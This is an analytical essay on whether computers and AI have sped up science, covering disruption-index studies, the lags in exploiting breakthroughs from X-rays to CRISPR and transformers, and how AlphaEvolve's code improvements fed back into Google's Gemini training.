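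Park and colleagues scored 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010 for how disruptive they were. The average score for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed nearly constant, although newspapers widely reported a decline in breakthroughs. The average fell because the rest of the literature grew so much. On this measure, science kept producing breakthroughs at about the same rate, but with much more effort.

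*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) argues that most of the decline came from faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, *B* and *R* are both zero, and a single later citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. The data contained about 970,000 papers with that score, which a bug in plotting software had hidden from the original graphs. Holst and colleagues also checked 100 such papers from a similar database, all listed without references, and found that 93 did have references. These faulty records are more common for older papers, so they make the past look more disruptive than it was. Without them, the decline in disruptiveness almost disappeared for papers and shrank for patents.

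*Nature* published the critique on August 12, 2026, together with a reply. In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) had rerun the analysis with the critics' own statistical model and still found a significant fall in disruptiveness of 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They also found that about 20% of the critics' main sample was not research, including obituaries, *Sushi For Dummies* and the *Captain Underpants* books, which cite nothing.

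The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. A fall of 0.082 is only about a fifth of the original drops of 0.36 and 0.48, so most of the decline seems to go away. The remaining fall is still nearly as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. The critics had also softened their title to say that faulty data "can partially drive" the decline. In a statement from their university, VUB, they added that their result does not show science becoming more groundbreaking either. Curry and Waltman (2026) concluded in *Disruption eruption* that research on science needs more openness, which is hard to achieve when most people can't access the main database.

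The meaning of the index would remain unsettled even with perfect records. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that the average score falls as the volume of citations grows. A later paper with 60 references is more likely than one with 20 to cite something that the earlier work also cited, which moves it from group *F* to group *B*. After correcting for this, they found that disruptiveness may have risen between 2005 and 2015, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*. Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors argue that a high score in the social sciences often reflects relabeled ideas and missing citations. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) describes their result as closer to noise than to breakthroughs.

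Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin and colleagues followed the careers of 12.5 million scientists and found that people produce less disruptive work as they get older, Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative* reports. An aging workforce could therefore lower average disruptiveness by itself, so any real decline need not mean that there is less left to discover.

### AI and the output of scientists

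Most of the data in these studies are too old to show any effect of recent AI. Newer studies compare scientists who use AI with scientists who don't, and find large differences in output.

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to recognize research that used AI and applied it to 41.3 million papers. The papers date from 1980 to 2025 and cover biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics, according to Physics World, so "AI" here includes decades of older methods as well as chatbots. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.85 times as many citations. But the range of topics shrank by 4.63% and engagement between scientists fell by 22%, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding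 individual capabilities*. A likely reason is that AI works best on problems with plenty of data, so it draws scientists toward the same ones.

AI probably doesn't explain most of the threefold difference. Scientists who adopt new methods early may also have more money, larger groups and more ambition. If AI tripled a scientist's output, a field in which 10% of researchers adopted it would publish 20% more papers. Yet Tijssen and colleagues found almost no growth in papers per university researcher between 2015 and 2021, while machine learning was spreading through many sciences.

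Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues used a better comparison. They followed authors before and after they started using language models, and compared them with similar authors who had not. The data were 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To recognize machine-assisted writing, the team had a GPT-3.5 model rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and looked for the resulting word patterns in later abstracts.

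*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that after researchers adopted a language model, they posted 36% more papers in a repository centered on physics, mathematics and computer science, 53% more in biology and 60% more in the social sciences and humanities. The gains were largest, up to 89%, among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and ranged from 24% to 46% among researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This suggests that much of the benefit came from easier writing in English, which speeds up the reporting of discoveries more than the research behind them.

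The extra papers may also be weaker. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication in a journal or at a conference for papers without signs of AI help, but a worse chance for AI-assisted papers, so editors can no longer infer much about the research from polished prose. However, adopters cited more books and slightly newer and less famous work, which suggests that they were finding a wider range of sources.

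Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect. They date an author's adoption from the first abstract that their detector flags, and someone in a productive period writes more abstracts that could be flagged. The models they studied are also very old now, so the current effect could be much larger.

A study that measured discoveries instead of papers would be more informative, but in 2025 MIT disowned a paper that claimed to do this, saying it had no confidence in the data. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, had reported in the 2024 paper that an AI tool greatly increased the discovery of new materials at a large company.

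*The Real Reason Science Is Broken*, a neuroscientist's essay in Persuasion, sums up the work of Hao's and Kusumegi's teams as more papers and fewer breakthroughs. The claim about papers is fair, but the claim about breakthroughs is a guess because neither team counted them.

### The overall trend, with and without computers

None of this evidence shows that science as a whole has sped up. The number of papers has grown roughly exponentially, the number of highly disruptive papers has stayed about constant, and American productivity growth has gradually fallen. A partial exception came in the 1990s, when productivity growth recovered enough to raise research productivity slightly. Computers and the internet contributed a lot to that recovery, but it faded in the following decade, as one would expect of a one-off speed-up.

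These data can't rule out a change that began very recently. Park's papers end in 2010, Bloom's figures in 2014 and Kusumegi's preprints in mid-2024. None covers the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI alone claimed more than 200 full solutions to open mathematical problems. Mathematics may well have sped up, but it is a small part of science, and its results are unusually easy to check.

Nobody seems to have estimated what the trend would have been without computers. It would almost certainly have been slower, since some research, such as particle physics at the Large Hadron Collider, could hardly exist without them, but the size of the effect is much less clear. If computers have made American research three times as productive as it would otherwise be, then without them the same effort would have produced a third of the growth, and research productivity would have fallen about 120-fold since the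 1930s instead of 41-fold. If computers have added only 10% to productivity, the fall without them would have been about 45-fold. The aggregate figures fit both cases equally well because they reflect only the combined effect of better tools and harder problems.

The calculation also assumes that research effort would have stayed the same without computers. But laboratories would have spent the money that now goes to computers and software on more people or other instruments. Measuring the effect properly would require comparing similar fields that adopted computers at different times, using a better measure of progress than the number of papers.

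## How quickly breakthroughs are exploited, 1895 to today

If computers have made science faster, people should put breakthroughs to use sooner than they did a century ago. This is easier to check than the pace of discovery, because breakthroughs and first uses have dates, and nobody has to decide how many small discoveries equal a large one. The dates seem at first to show the opposite. A surgeon was using X-rays within about three months of their discovery in 1895, while the gene-editing tool CRISPR took eleven years to become an approved treatment.

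Comparisons of how quickly breakthroughs are exploited often mix up three delays. The follow-up lag is the time from a breakthrough to the first research that builds on it. The application lag is the time from the breakthrough to its first working use. The diffusion lag is the time from that first use to wide adoption. The argument for a singularity depends mostly on the first two, which together make up the exploitation lag. A discovery usually has to spread widely before it changes the economy, but it can feed back into science as soon as one laboratory builds on it.

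### Seven breakthroughs

| Breakthrough | Follow-up research | First working use | Application lag | Wide adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, November 1895 | Early 1896 | Guiding surgery, February 1896 | 3 months | Large hospitals, about 1900 |
| Quantum mechanics, July 1925 | 1926–1928 | Transistor, December 1947 | 22 years | 1950s and 1960s |
| Nuclear fission, December 1938 | January 1939 | Reactor, December 1942 | 4 years | Power stations, 1970s and 1980s |
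| High-temperature superconductors, January 1986 | Late 1986 | Filters in phone networks, mid-1990s | About 10 years | Not yet |
| CRISPR gene editing, June 2012 | January 2013 | Approved therapy, November 2023 | 11 years | Not yet |
| Transformer, June 2017 | 2018 | Google Search, October 2019 | 2 years | ChatGPT, 2022–2023 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning method, January 2025 | Within days | On release | None | Within weeks |

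Wilhelm Röntgen noticed in November 1895 that an electrical discharge tube wrapped in black card made a screen glow across his darkened laboratory. He mailed his paper to colleagues on New Year's Day, along with a picture of the bones in his wife's hand. By mid-January John Hall-Edwards, a doctor in Birmingham, had photographed a needle under the skin of an associate's hand, and in February he used an X-ray image to guide an operation. Scientists published about a thousand papers on X-rays in 1896. Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity that year while checking whether glowing uranium salts gave off X-rays.

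Quantum mechanics had a short follow-up lag and a long application lag. Werner Heisenberg published the first version in 1925. By 1928 physicists had used the theory to explain why two hydrogen atoms bind together, how a nucleus can emit an alpha particle, and how electrons move through a crystal. The work on crystals grew into band theory, which explains why some solids conduct electricity and others don't. But John Bardeen and Walter Brattain didn't build the first transistor, at Bell Labs, until December 1947, 22 years after Heisenberg's paper. The lag is 16 years if measured from Alan Wilson's 1931 theory of semiconductors.

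In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, and over Christmas Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split. Niels Bohr told American physicists in January, and several laboratories confirmed the result within days. A review written at the end of 1939 covered nearly a hundred papers on fission. Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, though it initially produced only about half a watt. The first nuclear power station connected to a grid, in the Soviet Union, started operating in 1954. The application lag is therefore 4 years if the reactor counts as a use, or 15 if only the power station does.

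The discovery of high-temperature superconductors set off a similar rush. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found a ceramic that began to lose its electrical resistance at about 30 degrees above absolute zero. A year later another group had a material that worked at 93 degrees, warm enough to cool with cheap liquid nitrogen. In March 1987 nearly 2,000 physicists packed a conference session in New York that lasted until after three in the morning. Then progress toward applications slowed, because the ceramics are brittle and hard to make into long wires. A superconducting cable on Long Island began carrying power at transmission voltage in 2008.

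How long CRISPR took to be applied depends heavily on what counts as a use. Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed in June 2012 that a bacterial protein could cut DNA at a chosen place, and by January 2013 other teams had edited human cells with it. British regulators approved the first therapy, for two inherited blood disorders, in November 2023. By then, biologists had been using CRISPR as a laboratory tool for ten years. Laboratory use surely counts in an argument that science uses its own products to advance, and by that standard CRISPR was applied about as quickly as X-rays.

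Google researchers introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, in 2017. Two years later Google was using a descendant to interpret search queries, and in November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, moved even faster. In January 2025 it published a way of training a language model to reason by rewarding it for correct answers. Within days, researchers at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect on a number puzzle, using a small model, for about $30. A week after publication, DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

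DeepSeek's application lag of zero is partly a result of how the lag is measured. Röntgen's lag is counted from his discovery in the laboratory, but a company can keep a result private until the product is ready, so that publication and first use fall on the same day. OpenAI had also shown a reasoning model four months earlier without publishing its training method, so the breakthrough was older than the date in the table.

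The application lags show no clear trend. The early ones are 3 months, 4 years and 22 years, and the recent ones are 0, 2, 10 and 11 years. The kind of technology seems to matter more than the date. Software is applied quickly, while new materials and medical treatments that must go inside people take longer. The follow-up lags range from a few days to about a year across the whole period, which leaves little for computers to improve. Physicists in 1896 and 1939 were already following up as fast as the mail and the telegraph allowed.

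### From invention to product

Seven famous cases can't establish a trend, so several researchers have collected larger samples. Most of these researchers measure from the invention instead of the scientific breakthrough, because inventions are easier to date, so they leave out any delay between the two.

*A Survey of SPS* (1976), a PRC study of solar power satellites, summarizes data on 20 innovations from *Technology and the American Economy*, the 1960s report of a US national commission on technology and automation. On average, 19 years passed between an innovation becoming technically feasible and somebody seeing its commercial potential. Developing the product then took another 7 years. Little happened during most of the 19 years because some necessary element was still missing.

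By speeding up engineering, computers would most obviously shorten the 7 years of development, but halving them would cut the 26-year total by only 13%. Computers might also help people find the missing elements sooner, but that effect is much harder to predict. PRC doubted that the process could go much faster without an enormous effort in many directions at once.

An average over all 20 cases doesn't show whether the lag was shrinking. Klein (1977), in *From Invention to Commercialization*, describes nine innovations that took 18 years on average. The three completed after 1960 averaged 19 years, which shows no sign of acceleration. But one of them was the heart pacemaker, which took 32 years. The other two must have averaged about 12 or 13, so without the pacemaker the lag would appear to have fallen. Samples this small can't establish a trend. *Time for a Change* reports that Gerhard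 Mensch analyzed several hundred major innovations in 1975 and found a typical gap of 15 to 40 years between invention and first introduction.

The clearest evidence of a speed-up comes from Agarwal and Gort's *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (2001). For 46 major new products in the United States, the average time between commercial introduction and the arrival of later competitors fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the 20th century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986, or by roughly 3% a year.

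This is a large change, but it concerns the early part of the diffusion lag. The measurement starts when somebody is already selling the product, so it doesn't show that companies got from science to a product any sooner. Competitors might have arrived faster because markets were bigger, skilled employees changed jobs more easily, or more firms could copy a design. Computers probably explain little of the fall, since the period ends in 1986, when most companies had only recently bought their first personal computers.

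### How long technologies take to spread

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) found that technologies reached a country an average of 47 years after their invention, based on data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extended this work to 31 technologies, including solar power, electric cars and mobile phone networks, and found an average of 41 years across 139 countries.

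Neither team could simply look up when a technology arrived, because good records often begin later. They inferred the date from the shape of the growth curve. The use of a new technology in a country typically rises steeply and then more gently. In the model, the logarithm of its use contains the term

ln(*t* − *τ* − *D*),

where *t* is the current year, *τ* is the year of invention and *D* is the delay before the technology reached the country. If two countries have the same technology but one is still on the steep part of the curve, the model infers that it started later and gives it a larger *D*. The method is clever, but it doesn't always work. Only 57% of the technology-country pairs that Fink and colleagues examined gave a plausible and precise answer.

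Their results show that the average lag fell from 51 years for the telephone to 39 for cars, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G phone networks. Worldwide, the lag was about 1.1% shorter for each year later that a technology was invented. In advanced economies it was about 0.7% shorter, a rate that would halve the lag in roughly a century. Since advanced economies do most of the world's research, the slower rate is probably the better guide to how quickly scientists get new tools.

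Fink and colleagues also report that the decline steepened to 5.7% a year for technologies invented after 1990. This is weak evidence of the acceleration that the argument for a singularity depends on, because the group contains only three technologies, all of them generations of mobile phone network (2G, 3G and 4G). Operators could put much of the new equipment on towers they already had. The study also counts everyone a network covers, whether or not they use it.

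The starting dates aren't comparable either. Solar power's lag starts with the silicon cell that Bell Labs made in 1954, long before anyone could sell solar electricity at a competitive price. 4G's lag starts with its commercial launch in Norway in 2009, after years of development. Measured from a comparable stage, solar power's lag would be far shorter than the 56 years in the study.

Average lags for recent technologies also leave out countries that have not yet adopted them. The data end in 2023, so the longest lag that could have been observed for 4G is 14 years, and countries that take longer will raise the average when they are added. The same problem affects the study's main result, that lags fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000. However, by the study's own estimates, 15 years is close to the average for all technologies invented since 1950, and the two invented after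 2000 had lags of 7 years and 2 years.

The long-run decline probably survives these objections, because personal computers have existed for fifty years, long enough for a slow spread to be visible, and they spread quickly. But solar power took longer to spread than the telephone, and electric cars, which the study dates from a 1973 prototype, took 37 years, about as long as the original car. Cheap electronics and existing networks seem to explain much of the speed-up where it occurred. Where people had to replace expensive equipment or wait for costs to fall, lags have stayed about as long as they were in the twentieth century.

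### Older references

Citations give a rough measure of how quickly scientists build on new results. *Long-term variations in the aging of scientific literature* (Larivière, Archambault and Gingras, 2007), which examined references from 1900 to 2004, found that the median age of a cited paper in the natural sciences and engineering rose from about 4.5 years in 1955 to more than 7 in 2004. In medicine it rose from 4.5 to 5.5. If scientists had been building on new results sooner, one might have expected these ages to fall.

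The trend seems to have continued. *Cited Half-Life of the Journal Literature* (2015) covers 1997 to 2013 and measures the median age of a journal's cited articles. Even for artificial intelligence journals, where one might expect old work to lose its value quickly, this age averaged 6.9 years and grew by about a tenth of a year annually.

Yet older references don't have to mean slower follow-up. Larivière and colleagues found that the age of cited papers roughly tracked the age of all existing papers, as though authors were choosing from the literature at random. If they did choose at random, and the number of papers published each year grew by 10% a year, half of all references would be to papers less than about 7 years old. If growth slowed to 5%, the median age would rise to about 14 years, even though nobody had become slower to notice new results. The two world wars had a similar effect,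 as scientists published less and the average reference got older.

*The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024) measures the share of papers that nobody cites in their first two years, which is closer to measuring the follow-up lag. That share has fallen steadily in every discipline studied, and on average 91% of papers now get their first citation within two years. So the typical reference has become older, even though the typical paper is first cited sooner. Both can happen because reference lists have grown longer, leaving room for more old papers and more new ones. Longer lists also make an early citation weaker evidence of follow-up, since an author with 60 references to fill may mention a new paper without using it.

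The best evidence that computers have shortened the follow-up lag comes from two small fields. Physicists began sharing papers online in 1991 through arXiv, a free archive of preprints. Larivière and colleagues found that the median age of references in astronomy, which had been rising since about 1970, began to fall in 1991. In nuclear and particle physics, which also relied heavily on the archive, it began to fall in the mid-1990s. References in science as a whole kept getting older, which makes the archive a likely cause.

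Computers can also make references older, because people find and cite more old papers once old journals are online and searchable. This can't be the whole explanation for aging references, since scientists began citing older work more often in the 1960s, long before publishers put their back issues online. But because a computer can make research more efficient and its references older at the same time, the age of references is a poor test of whether computers help.

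### Longer waits for Nobel prizes

The growing delay before Nobel prizes also seems to suggest that science has slowed. *The Nobel Prize delay* (Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) measured the time between a discovery and its prize. Before 1940, 61% of physics prizes came within ten years of the discovery. After 1985, only 15% did, while 60% came after more than twenty years. Delays also grew in chemistry and medicine. On the curve fitted to the physics data, the delay doubles about every 58 years.

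Becattini and colleagues thought the most likely reason for the longer wait for Nobel Prizes was a shortage of recent breakthroughs. They doubted that a backlog of deserving work was the cause, because more breakthroughs should include more exceptional ones, comparable to relativity, and they saw no sign of these. The physicist Santo Fortunato, one of the team, later told Nature that big discoveries were becoming rarer but still won prizes quickly. Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research*, which reprints the article, gives CRISPR's eight-year wait as his example. Yian Yin of Cornell University mentioned another possibility, that scientists recognize the importance of some work only decades later.

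When a discovery wins a Nobel prize has little to do with when it is put to use. Bednorz and Müller won in 1987, less than two years after their discovery, but their superconductors still aren't widely used. Doudna and Charpentier won three years before regulators approved the first CRISPR therapy. By contrast, doctors had been using X-rays for almost six years when Röntgen received the first physics prize in 1901.

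The Higgs boson shows another way the prize delay can mislead. Theorists predicted the particle in 1964, experimenters found it in 2012, and François Englert and Peter Higgs won the prize in 2013. The committee took one year. The other 48 were a delay in the science itself, spent mainly building accelerators and detectors powerful enough to test the prediction.

### Were the early cases typical?

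X-rays and fission might make the early twentieth century look faster than it was. People remember them partly because applications followed so quickly, and slower discoveries of the same era are less memorable. Albert Einstein described stimulated emission, the process behind the laser, in 1917, but nobody built a laser until 1960. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911, but engineers could not make strong superconducting magnets until about 1961.

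Comparing similar technologies avoids some of this problem, but the answer depends on which pair is compared. Superconductors seem to have become quicker to exploit, since it took about 50 years to find a major use for the original kind and about 10 for the high-temperature kind. Medical imaging suggests the opposite. X-rays took three months to exploit, but nuclear magnetic resonance, which physicists first detected in ordinary matter in 1945, was not used to produce an image of a living human body until 1977.

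War helps explain how quickly fission was exploited. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, spent about $2 billion, an extraordinary sum at the time, and its managers could try several approaches at once without waiting to learn which one worked. War research also helped the transistor by producing the very pure germanium needed for radar detectors. But war can also cause delays. Klein attributes the pacemaker's 32 years partly to the Second World War, which took medical resources away from it.

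Scientists published the genome of the coronavirus behind Covid-19 in January 2020, and American regulators authorized two messenger RNA vaccines that December. This was about four times as fast as the path from fission to the first reactor. The emergency shortened the last step, but the main scientific ideas were older. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published the chemical change that made such vaccines practical, so the application lag of that breakthrough was 15 years.

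Apparatus was also cheap in 1895. Any good physics department already had the tube and electrical coil needed to make X-rays, so hundreds of people could start at once. Hahn and Strassmann's equipment fitted on a table. High-temperature superconductors were just as accessible in 1987, when any laboratory with an oven could bake the new ceramics in a few days, and the rush that year was much like the one that followed Hahn and Strassmann's work in 1939. Anyone who rented a graphics chip could try DeepSeek's method. The cost of equipment seems to explain the follow-up lag better than the date does.

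The small size of the physics community in the 1920s probably also helped. A few centers, including Göttingen, Copenhagen, Cambridge and Zurich, produced much of quantum mechanics, and the leading theorists knew one another and wrote letters constantly. A researcher could keep up with the whole subject, which nobody can do in modern biology. But a large community can pursue more ideas at once, and it's not obvious which effect is stronger.

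Finally, quantum mechanics made many problems solvable at once. Physicists had spent years collecting facts that the old theory couldn't explain, and the new theory explained them one after another. Paul Dirac later said that in those days it was easy for a second-rate physicist to do first-rate work. The progress from 1925 to 1928 therefore reflects an unusual supply of problems ready to be solved as well as quick work. Progress was about as fast in the first years after CRISPR or the transformer, which are the fair modern comparison because researchers also had a powerful new tool and a long list of things to try it on.

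These adjustments remove most of the evidence that people exploited breakthroughs faster in the early twentieth century. They reveal a modern speed-up only in software.

### What computers could have shortened

Another test is how much of the delay in each case was due to calculation. For X-rays, almost none was. Computers later made possible the CT scanner, which combines many X-ray measurements into a picture of a slice through the body. No number of clerks could have done the arithmetic quickly enough for routine use. Doctors scanned the first patient in 1971.

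In quantum mechanics, slow calculation held back some of the follow-up research. The equation for a molecule is easy to write down but very hard to solve, and early theorists worked with pencils and mechanical calculators. With a modern computer, they could have covered decades of quantum chemistry in a few years. A computer would have helped much less with the transistor, which needed purer crystals and a better understanding of how electrons behave at a crystal's surface. Bardeen and Brattain developed their device largely through experiments.

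Calculation also took up only a small part of the time before the first reactor ran. Fermi's team needed hundreds of tons of very pure graphite and about 50 tons of uranium, most of it as oxide, and industry had never produced either material in that quantity and purity. High-temperature superconductors would have posed a more basic problem even with faster computers, because physicists still have no agreed theory of why they superconduct.

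Moderna settled the sequence of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after the virus's genome became public. The first volunteer received an injection 63 days later, and regulators authorized the vaccine nine months after that. Designing the sequence took 2 of about 340 days, so an infinitely fast computer would have saved less than 1% of the time. The saving would have been so small partly because computers had already helped speed up design, whereas a laboratory in 1980 would have needed years to work out the genome alone.

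In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing therapy made for his own rare mutation, about six months after they began developing it. Computers helped them choose the edit and look for places in his DNA where the editor might cut by mistake. But this speed also depended on more than a decade of earlier research on editing tools and how to deliver them to the liver, which later treatments of this kind can build on.

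Unlike all of these breakthroughs, the transformer mainly needed more computing power. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 14,000 times as much computation to train as the largest transformer in Google's 2017 paper. Faster chips would have brought language models forward, perhaps by years. Language models also spread quickly because people already owned computers. Hundreds of millions of people could open ChatGPT in a browser, without new roads, power stations or telephone lines.

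Follow-up work in mathematics may now come about as quickly as in software, since mathematicians can build on an AI-written proof without assembling apparatus or recruiting patients. Applying the results might still take as long as ever.

### A century in ten years

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, offers a way to picture a speed-up far larger than any of these. It imagines all the developments of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific would come in late 1925 and the first Moon landing in mid-1929. Physicists would discover fission in mid-1926, and the first test of an atomic bomb would follow about 200 days later. (Dividing the real interval by ten gives nearer 240.)

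If a century of progress were compressed into a decade, physicists would get from Heisenberg's theory to the transistor in 27 months, and from the discovery of fission to Fermi's reactor in less than five months. For comparison, Fink and colleagues estimate that the time a technology takes to reach advanced economies has been falling by about 0.7% a year. At that rate, it would take about 340 years to fall tenfold.

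If everything sped up tenfold, nobody would notice, because people would also think, talk and age ten times as fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore focuses on what would stay slow. It compares the situation to living through a century of normal technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

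The essay predicts that AI will bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. It expects the largest gains in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains in particle physics and drug development. The historical cases support that ordering, but they give weaker support for a tenfold speed-up, because only the software cases come close to it.

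Even a tenfold speed-up could be a one-off. If a century's worth of discoveries were compressed into ten years, the next century's worth might take another ten years or only five.

A tenfold speedup would be hard to reach everywhere, as the example of CRISPR shows. Its eleven years would become about 14 months. But in the main trial of the first CRISPR therapy, for sickle cell disease, a patient counted as a success only after at least 12 months in a row without a severe pain crisis. That would leave about two months to edit the first human cells, test the treatment in animals, learn to manufacture it, recruit patients and convince regulators.

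## How discoveries feed back into better computing

Most medical discoveries would not improve computers, even if doctors could put them to use ten times as quickly. The argument for a singularity depends on discoveries that make computers better at research, and only a small part of science produces them. Computers could make cosmology and archaeology a hundred times faster, but measuring the expansion of the universe more precisely or dating a buried settlement would add to human knowledge without improving computers.

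There are accidental exceptions. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, to help physicists share information, and it went on to help researchers in every field. But such accidents are too rare to drive a regular cycle. Mathematics is much closer to computing and may have sped up more than any other science, yet Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for OpenAI's October results.

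### Routes and delays

Discoveries feed back into computing by several routes. The delays below are rough estimates of the time from a promising result to its use on researchers' computers.

| Route | What improves | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Existing computers do the same job with less work | Days to months |
| Training methods | The next AI model learns more from the same amount of computing | Months to a year |
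| Chip design | New chips do more per second or per watt | 2 to 4 years |
| Chip manufacture | Factories fit more transistors on a chip | 10 to 30 years for a new technique |
| Energy and materials | Data centers get more or cheaper power, and chips waste less | A few years for a power plant, decades for a new technology |
| Revenue | Companies buy more hardware | 1 to 3 years |

Algorithms are the fastest route because a company can send new code to all its machines within days. Training methods take longer because developers usually try an idea on small models first and then wait for the next large one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that progress in algorithms and training methods cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

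Hardware is much slower to improve. Engineers often need years to design a chip, which then has to be manufactured and installed. AI may already be improving the designs. *递归自我改进* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports an OpenAI claim of up to about 14% improvement on a combined measure of power, performance and area, though people still do much of the engineering and checking.

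New manufacturing techniques can take decades to reach products. Extreme ultraviolet lithography uses light of very short wavelength to print the finest features on today's chips. Hiroo Kinoshita presented the first images from this technique in Japan in 1986, but phones with chips made this way didn't go on sale until 2019. Computers can help with simulations, but engineers still had to build a light source, mirrors and a machine that worked reliably in a factory.

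Revenue is the only route by which every science can contribute to computing. A company that sells an AI-designed drug can spend the profits on computers, even though the drug itself doesn't improve computing. Investors can also pay in advance, so spending on hardware can far exceed what AI earns. But money buys more chips of the existing kinds, not better ones, and if the factories are already full, extra orders mostly raise prices.

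Short delays matter because small gains can compound. If engineers improved performance by 1% every week, it would rise more than 170-fold in ten years, far more than with a manufacturing technique that took ten years to double it. The quick improvements probably run out sooner, though, since a program that already does only the necessary calculations can't get much faster without a better chip.

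### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is a good example of the fast routes because Google has used the results and published figures. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) compares it with other systems that use language models to schedule work on computers. Of these systems, only AlphaEvolve had developers who reported using their results in production.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches for better computer code by repeatedly editing a program and testing the result. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a test that scores each version. In each round, AlphaEvolve gives one of Google's Gemini models an earlier version to edit, along with other good versions and their scores. It then runs and scores the edited program and stores it for later rounds. Quick tests eliminate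 many bad versions before the tests that need more computation. A smaller Gemini model suggests most of the edits, and a larger one occasionally suggests better ones.

Novikov and colleagues tried this on four parts of Google's computing system. (TPUs are Google's own AI chips.)

| What AlphaEvolve searched | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for assigning jobs to machines | Simulated data centers, then recent workloads kept out of the search | Recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources |
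| Rules for dividing up large matrix multiplications | Running time on real TPUs, with half the input sizes held back | 23% faster on average, and Gemini's training time fell by 1% |
| A circuit in a TPU | Area and power, plus checks that the circuit still did the same job | Removed some unnecessary bits |
| Code for attention, the core calculation in a transformer | Running time, with outputs compared to the original's | 32% faster, and 15% for the surrounding code |

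The scheduling rule is short enough to check by hand. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processing power that a job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score, other things being equal. If a job would use half of the free processing power and half of the free memory on one machine, that machine scores −3. If it would use a tenth of the processing power but half of the memory on another, the second machine scores −5.8. The rule therefore favors the first machine. On the second, the job might leave behind processors that nobody could use for lack of memory. In a fleet of a million machines, a saving of 0.7% is like getting 7,000 more.

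The 23% and 1% figures in the second row describe the same improvement. AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel, a small program that the chips run over and over, by 23%. This cut the kernel's running time by about 19% but training time by only 1%, so the kernel must have taken up about 5% of training time, which is the most that any speed-up of it could have saved.

AlphaEvolve also saved engineers time, which could matter more if they then make other improvements. Novikov and colleagues report that it cut work on the kernel from months to days. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), describes a cut from weeks to days, so the size of the saving is unclear.

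The circuit improvement was more modest than it sounds, because other design software used later in the process found the same change independently, as Novikov and colleagues acknowledge. A year later the program had become a regular tool for designing TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). It had also taken two days, instead of months, to find better rules for deciding what data to keep in fast memory. The company still did not say how much sooner a new Gemini model arrived as a result.

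AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. This was the first improvement in this setting since Volker Strassen's 1969 method, which needs 49. Although AI systems spend much of their time multiplying matrices, they generally use the ordinary method, because methods like Strassen's need more additions and move more data, which can cancel out the saving. The discovery that shortened Gemini's training was the less celebrated rule for dividing up the work.

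People decided what AlphaEvolve should improve and how to score it. JetBrains, a software company that uses the program, says engineers still own "the benchmark, review, and release decision" (InfoQ, 2026). The method also needs an automatic score, so it can't search for a better manufacturing process if people have to carry out each attempt in a laboratory.

### Why a 1% saving doesn't sustain itself

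AlphaEvolve used Gemini models to find a faster way to train later Gemini models, but the 1% reduction in training time shortens a 100-day run by only one day.

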